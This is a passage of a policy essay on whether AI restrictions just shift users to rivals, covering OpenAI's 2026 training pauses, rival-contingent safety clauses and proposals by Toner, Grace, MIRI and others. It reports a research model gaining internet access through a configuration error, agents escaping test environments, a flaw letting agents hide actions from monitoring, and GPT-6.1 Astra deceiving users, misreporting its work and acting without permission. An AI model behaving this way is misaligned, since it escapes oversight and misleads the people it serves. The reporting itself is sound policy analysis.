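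OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs then resumed, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. It still released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

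Customers can keep using existing models during a training pause, so they have no immediate reason to switch. Any displacement would have to occur among developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, seems to have had developers in mind when he spoke to reporters in August about the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

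The pause made sense whether or not rivals carried on, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents, which couldn't attack anyone while they weren't running. The displacement argument is much stronger when the danger comes from a capability being publicly available, since a rival can supply the same capability.

### The September pause and its aftermath

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

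OpenAI used some of that time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and some of these let them reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions. The pause therefore also benefited people outside OpenAI, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

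OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that agents now train with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but does not specify those safeguards.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

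Competitors kept releasing models in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI also released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during its own pause (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). These launches don't show that a rival took advantage of the pause, because training and testing a model takes far longer than 11 days.

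No existing measurement could detect an effect as small as 11 days of progress. At the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 11 days adds about a third of a point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while the uncertainty range for a single model can exceed 10 points. A rival level with OpenAI on 20 September could therefore have gained 11 days on it without anyone outside the two companies being able to tell.

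### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's other decision in September did withhold a model from customers. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October as the new model behind ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done. It had also deceived users more often than the previous version. *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (InfoCity, 2026) adds that it sometimes began tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe.

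InfoCity reports that the September pause had not affected GPT-6.1 Astra, and that OpenAI planned to base later GPT-6 models on that model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October the cancelled one would have appeared. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

Competition continued throughout. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI released the model days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also emphasises efficiency and lower costs for businesses.

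Some customers may have chosen Anthropic or an open model in October because OpenAI had released nothing new, but no published figures show this. Few customers would probably have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra as it was. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI gave up less by withholding it than it would have by withholding a reliable model with dangerous skills. The case shows only that a developer can hold back alone for a few weeks, while its rivals carry on, when it also has commercial reasons to.

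### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The two companies have written versions of the displacement argument into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had stopped would be less able to do useful safety research.

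Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause is based on marginal risk, the harm that one more system adds to what existing systems make possible. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, so the clause may change.

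An unconditional pledge to pause would be hard to keep. A company would lose most by pausing when its rivals were closest, which is also when a pause would delay a dangerous capability least. A company that expects to break such a pledge may do better to say so in advance.

The objection to these clauses is that if every company may relax its rules when one rival is careless, a single careless company can release all of them from their commitments. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of maintaining comparable safeguards. All four would do so with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the developer would have an excuse to relax 59% of the time. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival sets a lower limit, but that limit drops if the rival's safeguards get weaker.

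The companies also judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see, and requires a public announcement. Anthropic's condition is harder to check because a company's lead depends partly on models its competitors have not released. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to conclude that its lead is too small.

The events of 2026 don't settle how much this matters. OpenAI paused twice and cancelled a release while its competitors carried on, so it is evidently willing to hold back alone in some cases. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also called for the whole industry to slow down. On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning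 run continues. But its pauses lasted days or weeks and dealt with faults in its own systems. Neither company has yet faced the situation the clauses were written for, in which it has a reliable but dangerous model, a rival has already released something similar, and holding back would mean losing customers for months.

If that happens, the strength of the marginal-risk argument will depend on how the rival released its model. If the rival has published the weights of an equally dangerous model, a second developer's restraint does little to stop anyone who can run it. If the rival offers only a hosted service, a government can still order it to withdraw the model. A second developer that relaxed its own rules in response would make that order less useful by supplying a substitute.

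## Four policy conclusions drawn from the evidence

Most people in this debate accept that open models follow closed ones within months, but they disagree about what governments should do. Some would use the delay to build defences. Others would try to lengthen it, alone or by agreement with rivals, or would leave models open and control how people use them or the chips that run them. Several of these arguments predate the best studies of AI services, so they are based more on history and the falling cost of training than on measured displacement.

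### Build resilience rather than restrict access

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying to keep advanced models from terrorists indefinitely, though she accepts that such models could help them carry out massively harmful attacks. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The most advanced models need huge computing clusters, which a government can find. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and one that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

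She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure companies rework their cybersecurity. She still favours lengthening the buffer with limited delays to open releases. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed complementing controls on development with adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

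Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more opposed to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few suppliers creates single points of failure. A flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A country that had relied on secrecy would also be badly prepared if the weights leaked.

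One conclusion is that most defences should be placed where an attack arrives. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns and a browser can block a fake website. These defences don't depend on which model wrote the message, so they would still work if the fraudster switched from a closed model to an open one.

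Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), points out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by a few months at most, and they conclude that defences are the urgent priority.

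The main objection is that defenders may not use the time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws within weeks, but repairing them took longer. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, because a country that depends on restriction will suffer more when a technical advance makes dangerous models cheap to train. This is a good reason for governments to act, but they may still fail to do so.

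*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with earlier technologies, arguing that AI could differ from them even if its effects arrive gradually. But it says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Toner makes the more damaging concession that the buffer may prove too short if AI advances very quickly, and that her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

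An example with invented numbers shows why resilience and delay work better together, and why a short delay helps most when defenders are nearly ready. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems and attackers get a capable open model after 6. The hospitals are then exposed for 12 months. A restriction that delays the model by 3 months reduces the exposure to 9 months. A programme that halves the hospitals' preparation time reduces it to 3 months without the restriction, and doing both eliminates it.

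### Restrict anyway, because delay has value even if it ends

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people worried about catastrophe from AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Grace suspects they tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay, and a rule that misses some projects as worthless. This is close to the mistake of judging an imperfect restriction against a perfect one.

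She lists valuable technologies that people have held back because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Biologists paused some early experiments on recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

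Grace also notes that countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar limits without a treaty. Her best example for the displacement question is human gene editing. A country that allowed it might have gained an advantage, yet hardly any research moved for that reason. Later evidence from software also supports her general point. America's encryption export rules weakened common products for two decades, and when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, the public had no model of that size for about six months, until students published their own version.

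Other items on her list fit the displacement argument better. Governments have held back the legal development of recreational drugs, and an illegal industry meets the demand. Where they held back nuclear power, utilities met much of the demand with coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. Cloning and gene editing may have been easier to stop because few people wanted them and even fewer relied on them, but demand for AI is more like demand for electricity.

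The strep A ban also shows that delay can do harm. If a vaccine would have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, a 30-year delay led to 1.5 million of them. Nobody knows whether an effective vaccine would have arrived sooner without the ban, but anyone arguing for delay has to count the benefits lost as well as the safety gained.

Grace spends the most time on the objection that a careful country or company that slows down lets a reckless one win. She answers with a two-player game in which each player can give up 1 unit to build a powerful AI system. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 units and neither takes anything from the other.

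Building alone is therefore worth 9 − 20*p* on average, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and staying out is worth −10. Grace sets *p* at 50%, so a player does best by copying the other. With her other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if *p* is below 45%, copy the other player if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

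So in this game, a player does better by stopping, whatever its rival does, only when disaster is very likely. When the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, both players do better if they can trust each other to stop, which is an argument for an agreement. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. In another of her models, a player should put all its effort into safety even while its rival races, because half of its safety work also protects the rival. She concludes that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume, but she thinks only that slowing down is probably worth trying.

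### Restrict jointly, because restriction by one party fails

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes superintelligence built with current methods would most likely be catastrophic. MIRI also accepts the displacement argument as it applies to developers. It calls a unilateral halt by the leading country "most likely insufficient", because the second-place country would catch up and carry on. Pilz and colleagues' arithmetic leads to the same conclusion when the two countries spend similar amounts.

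MIRI therefore proposes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China, and it published a draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty would work mainly through chips, because so few companies can make them. Its main limits are:

- developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors;
- nobody could use more than 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model, or more than 10²⁴ for any training;
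- owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility;
- governments would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

These limits are far stricter than anything now in force. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 20 times the permitted maximum, and OpenAI reportedly used about 100 times as much for GPT-6 Astra. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, nearly 50 times MIRI's threshold.

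The chip limit and the training limit work together reasonably well. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about nine days to reach 10²² operations but two and a half years to reach 10²⁴. More efficient methods would gradually make the limits less effective. If the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months, as it once did for image classification, a result that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²³ in two and a half years. The draft therefore restricts research and lets officials lower the thresholds.

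MIRI proposes offering non-member countries access to the members' computing clusters if they join, and banning chip sales to them and imports of their AI services if they don't. The treaty would also let members attack a superintelligence project with cyber or military force, but only in an emergency or after trying other measures. MIRI argues that the coalition could succeed without every country if it included those that make or own most of the chips.

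Some evidence suggests that joint restrictions work better than single ones. In Britain, use of legal film services rose after courts blocked many piracy sites at once, but blocking one site produced no lasting rise. However, a single government with authority over the internet providers imposed those blocks. Joint restrictions on AI would require the United States and China to restrain themselves and inspect each other, yet their 2025 dispute over chips and rare earths ended with both sides making concessions on export controls.

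Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who designed the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI answers that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a near miss, and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that comparisons with nuclear treaties inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. MIRI's smaller steps would be useful even if the full treaty never followed, which partly answers that objection.

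Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a milder form of joint restraint in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, the evaluators were the only proposal Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can make a company's claims about its progress easier to check, which any later agreement would need, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves.

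Neither proposal would do much about models people have already downloaded. MIRI's proposal mainly limits training and research, and many existing open models can run on fewer than 16 H100s. A treaty might therefore prevent the next dangerous capability, but today's displaced users would still have the same alternatives.

### Keep models open and govern their use or the hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to keep open-weight models available because much of the world has few alternatives. He cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the graphics processors that AI models usually run on. Without open models, organisations elsewhere would have to depend on foreign companies for advanced AI.

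For his claim that restrictions cause displacement, Gomes relies entirely on evidence other people collected, including a prosecution for chip smuggling, Gartner's survey of employers and a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face. This evidence shows that people can get round restrictions and that some do. It does not measure displacement, because none of it compares activity before and after a restriction on AI models or follows users from a closed model to an open one.

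He would put the controls in the chips instead of the models. A tamper-proof security processor on each AI chip could check how it was being used without revealing the user's data. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size;
- the most capable models would run only in verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copies;
- chips would have to check in periodically, and would lose some capability if they missed a deadline.

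Chips without internet access could use licences that expire. To prevent abuse, several parties would have to approve any decision to disable chips, and the rules would lapse unless governments renewed them.

The rule about verified installations seems hard to reconcile with keeping models open, because people can't download a model and run it wherever they like if it runs only in approved installations. For the most capable models, Gomes's plan would be closer to controlled access than an open release. The plan also depends on replacing hardware. Existing chips would keep working for years without the full controls, and Gomes accepts that some users would evade the system. He compares it to door locks, which are useful even though they don't stop every burglar.

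Others would focus on how people obtain and use models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote for the Atlantic Council under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code". He recommends prosecuting account fraud and trade-secret theft, and letting the government refuse to buy particular models without banning them for everyone else. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that companies selling access to closed models are best placed to stop abuse, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of requests. He cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

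Stout also cites a study that comes closer to measuring how suppliers respond to restriction. It found that Chinese imports of the goods controlled by a 2007 American export rule fell in the short term. Affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. This supports the claim in the displacement argument that a restriction leads somebody to build a substitute, though the evidence is for physical goods and over years.

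The case for openness is also partly about competition. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), which Xu wrote with the newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and warns that American limits on them would push other countries towards Chinese models. The article also claims that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix their faults. That argument works better for ordinary software, whose code a programmer can read, than for billions of numerical weights. The article accepts that open models approaching the capability of the best closed ones may need monitoring.

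The best objection is that nobody can police what people do with a model they run privately until the harm is visible. Özcan and colleagues add that without testing before release, people might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after criminals had misused it. They propose releasing models in tiers and making weights public only when there is credible evidence that developers and governments can manage the risks.

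Supporters of openness can answer that attackers still need other things that governments can control, such as laboratory materials or a way to launder money. Gomes would also make companies liable for selling products built on unsafe modified models, which might discourage careless businesses but not criminals. These answers are persuasive for fraud and most other common crimes, but much less so for an attack that could kill thousands of people, where punishment afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. Tiered release seems the better policy for that risk, provided that developers in other countries don't publish equivalent weights first.

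### The factual beliefs behind the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about which danger matters most. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Stout write mainly about people misusing AI, where total harm depends on how many people have access and what they do with it. Grace and MIRI worry more about an AI system that nobody can control, which a single project could be enough to create. A displacement rate of 20% might be a good result for a policy against fraud but a disaster for a ban on superintelligence, if the 20% included one capable laboratory.

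None of these authors gives a figure for the displacement rate. Where an argument's supporters haven't stated a belief directly, the table shows what the argument implies.

| Factual belief | Build resilience | Restrict for the sake of delay | Restrict jointly | Keep models open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement rate | High eventually, because any fixed capability gets cheaper | Well below 100% for long enough to matter | High if one country acts, low if the main chip powers act together | High unless people have a supervised alternative |
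| Length of the delay | Months, or at most a couple of years | Uncertain, but more than zero | Long enough to learn how to build superintelligence safely | Too short to justify the lost access and competition |
| What defenders do with it | Secure hospitals, power grids and laboratories, if governments organise and pay for it | Safety research and more careful development | Safety research, better verification and stronger infrastructure | Less than they could do with open models of their own |
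| Harm per use in open channels | Manageable with good defences where attacks arrive | Less important than whether anyone builds a dangerous system | Unacceptable once a model approaches superintelligence | Usually low, and lower still with controls on chips or conduct |
| Whether joint enforcement is attainable | Unlikely for cheap capabilities, more plausible for the largest clusters | Partly, through shared norms and similar national laws | Yes, through control of the chip supply | Possibly for chips, but not for copied files |
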